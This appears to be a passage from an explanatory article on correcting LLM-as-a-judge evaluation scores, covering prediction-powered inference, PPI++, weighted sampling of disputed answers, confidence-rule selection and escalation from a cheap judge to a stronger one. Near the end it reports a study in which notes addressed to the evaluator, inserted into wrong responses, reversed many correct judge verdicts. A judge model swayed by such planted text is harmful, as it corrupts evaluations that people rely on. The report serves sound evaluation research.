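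### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many judge labels with a few human ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, it measures the average difference between the judge and people on the responses that both graded:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small set

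In the invented test, the judge's average on the 200 shared responses was 12 percentage points (24/200) below the human average, so the corrected score is 70 + 12 = 82 percent.

A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the judge's labels count:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

Setting λ to 0 gives the human average alone, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. A poor judge gets a low λ. The best λ for the invented test is about 0.49. The table compares the methods using the published variance formulas.

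| Method | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels only | 70% | 2.8 points, around the wrong value |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 82% | 6.6 points |
| Human labels only | 81.5% | 5.4 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 82% | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 82% | 4.2 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the most efficient estimator possible when labels are simply correct or incorrect.

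However, the small set must resemble the responses being scored. If people had labeled a harder sample in which only half the responses were correct, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would accept about 44 percent of it. The difference would be about 6 points instead of 12, and prediction-powered inference would give 76 percent. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 82 percent, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many responses are correct.

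Some scores combine several human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label each document but the score describes a whole page of results. The same is true of tests of cited answers when people check each citation but the score describes the whole response.

### When correction reverses a comparison

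The Rogan-Gladen correction saves the most human work when researchers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets.

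| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was better at biology, but the raw scores favored Qwen, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the error. Because the intervals were narrow, the wrong conclusion would have looked reliable.

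The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, explains much of this. Called Youden's J, it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the error rates, by a factor of about 11 when J is 0.09. PPI++ does better because it gives a poor judge less weight. In biology, its estimate of the gap had the right direction but was still too large.

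Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates across models, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler also asks researchers to say what their intervals cover and, when J is low, to make weaker claims rather than pick the method with the most favorable result.

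Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce false positives too often. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, possibly because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one system's style can produce a significant difference.

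Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to common significance tests. It reports nothing when there are fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2.

### Checking disputed answers more often

When answers are sampled at random for human labeling, much of the effort goes to easy ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes how FactForm's developers instead concentrated on answers where graders' verdicts differed. FactForm's verdict differed from that of at least one of three other language-model graders on 167 of 998 answers. People labeled all 167, plus a random 233 of the other 831.

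A plain average over these 400 answers would exaggerate the errors, because disputed answers make up 42 percent of the sample but only 17 percent of the full set. The researchers therefore weighted each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. A disputed answer counts once, and each undisputed answer counts 831/233 (about 3.57) times.

Suppose a grader is wrong on 50 of the disputed answers and 7 of the others. The unweighted error rate is 57/400, or 14.3 percent. The weighted rate is (50 + 7 × 3.57) / 998, or 7.5 percent. Weighting lowered FactForm's actual balanced error by about as much, from 0.146 to 0.077.

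This design suits comparisons between graders because their scores differ mainly on the answers they dispute. The random part is still necessary because all the graders may make the same mistake. But each mistake found there counts for more than three answers, so a few human labeling errors can noticeably change the result. The disputed answers were also harder for people to label, with a kappa between the two annotators of 0.50, compared with 0.85 on the random part.

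### Which answers the judge gets wrong

Correcting an average does not correct the individual labels used to compute it, and some uses depend on those labels. For example, a pilot study in the same paper used them to choose a *confidence rule*, which assigns each answer a probability of being correct. A system can then withhold answers whose probability falls below a threshold.

Two models answered 300 questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers compared this raw confidence with several alternatives, including versions recalibrated using labeled answers. They chose the option with the lowest *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

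The rules were fitted and chosen using exact-match labels. When exact match also labeled the 141 test answers, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower than raw confidence. With human labels, their score was 0.103 higher, so raw confidence was the better choice. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than raw confidence did and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones.

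Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42 percent, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. All its errors therefore made low confidence look wise. The following identity gives the size of the effect:

Δ(grader) − Δ(human) = −2 × Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(sᵢ − yᵢ)

Δ is the Brier score of rule A minus that of rule B, so a negative value favors A. For answer i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two rules' probabilities, sᵢ is the grader's label, yᵢ is the human label and wᵢ is the answer's weight in the average. Expanding the squares gives the identity, because the terms without the rules' probabilities cancel.

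In this example, two correct answers each have a weight of ½. Rule A gives them probabilities of 0.72 and 0.90, and rule B gives them 1.00 and 0.90. Rule A's probabilities come from the pilot, and rule B's are invented.

| Labels | Brier score, rule A | Brier score, rule B | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct (human) | 0.044 | 0.005 | B |
| Grader rejects the first answer | 0.264 | 0.505 | A |
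| Grader rejects the second answer | 0.444 | 0.405 | B |

In the second row, the identity gives a shift of −2 × ½ × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.28, which is enough to reverse the choice. In the third row, the grader makes the same number of errors, but the two rules agree on the affected answer, so the shift is zero. The direction of the error also matters, because wrongly accepting an answer favors the more confident rule.

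Language-model judges can cause the same problem. One judge with a five-point scale chose the wrong rule for Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions in every run. When the researchers shuffled its errors among answers with the same source, model and human label, it chose wrongly in only 8.2 percent of shuffles. Averaging more runs would not have helped, because averaging removes random variation but not consistent errors.

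The pilot was small. In a repeat with new questions, the rule chosen by exact match was only 0.017 worse than raw confidence when scored against human labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Another approach is to improve the individual verdicts by sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, the low-cost judge that returns only a label and its probabilities. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case without seeing JEV's verdict, and its verdict replaces JEV's.

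In the main tests, the judges chose the better of two responses. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.9 before testing it on 1,610 pairs from two benchmarks. They later ran the scheme live on 570 new pairs, with stricter thresholds.

| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 27% |
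| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 67% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 76% |

Across the first two rows, the scheme was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41 percent of its cost. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes, and JEV's errors were mostly among its less confident verdicts. The savings were smaller in the live test, which had harder questions about correctness.

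The best threshold depends on the task, so users need their own labeled cases to set it. Li and colleagues first chose the cheapest threshold that lost no more than two points of accuracy on the labeled sample. In simulations, this rule exceeded the two-point limit on other cases 40 to 50 percent of the time. A safer rule requires the lower confidence limit of the change in accuracy to stay above −2 points:

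average change − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of the change across n cases. With about 100 labels, this rule exceeded the limit about 5 percent of the time.

Checking answers against supplied evidence is closer to the grading described in earlier sections. On 3,000 such judgments, JEV was right 87.3 percent of the time and GPT-6 was right 88.4 percent of the time. Escalating 17 percent of the cases to GPT-6 would have kept almost all of its accuracy at a fifth of the cost. However, Li and colleagues calculated this afterwards instead of fixing the threshold in advance.

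A stored reference answer may reduce the need to escalate. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 judges of this type, including a newer version of JEV. On JudgeBench, a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 raised that version's accuracy from 82.3 to 91.4 percent, close to the 93.1 percent that GPT-5.6 scored with reasoning.

Escalation cannot catch errors that the first judge makes confidently. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9 percent when the worse response was more elaborately written, and on 1.5 percent when the better response was. On general prose with no reference, its average confidence was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5 percent of the time.

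The response can also mislead the judge. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the incorrect response in each pair, which reversed 23.3 percent of the newer JEV's correct verdicts. The rate for the other judges of this type ranged from 0 to 49 percent. If the judge's confidence remains high with such a note present, the case does not reach the stronger judge.

Some errors survive even when the case does reach the second judge. Of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, GPT-6 made 15 as well.
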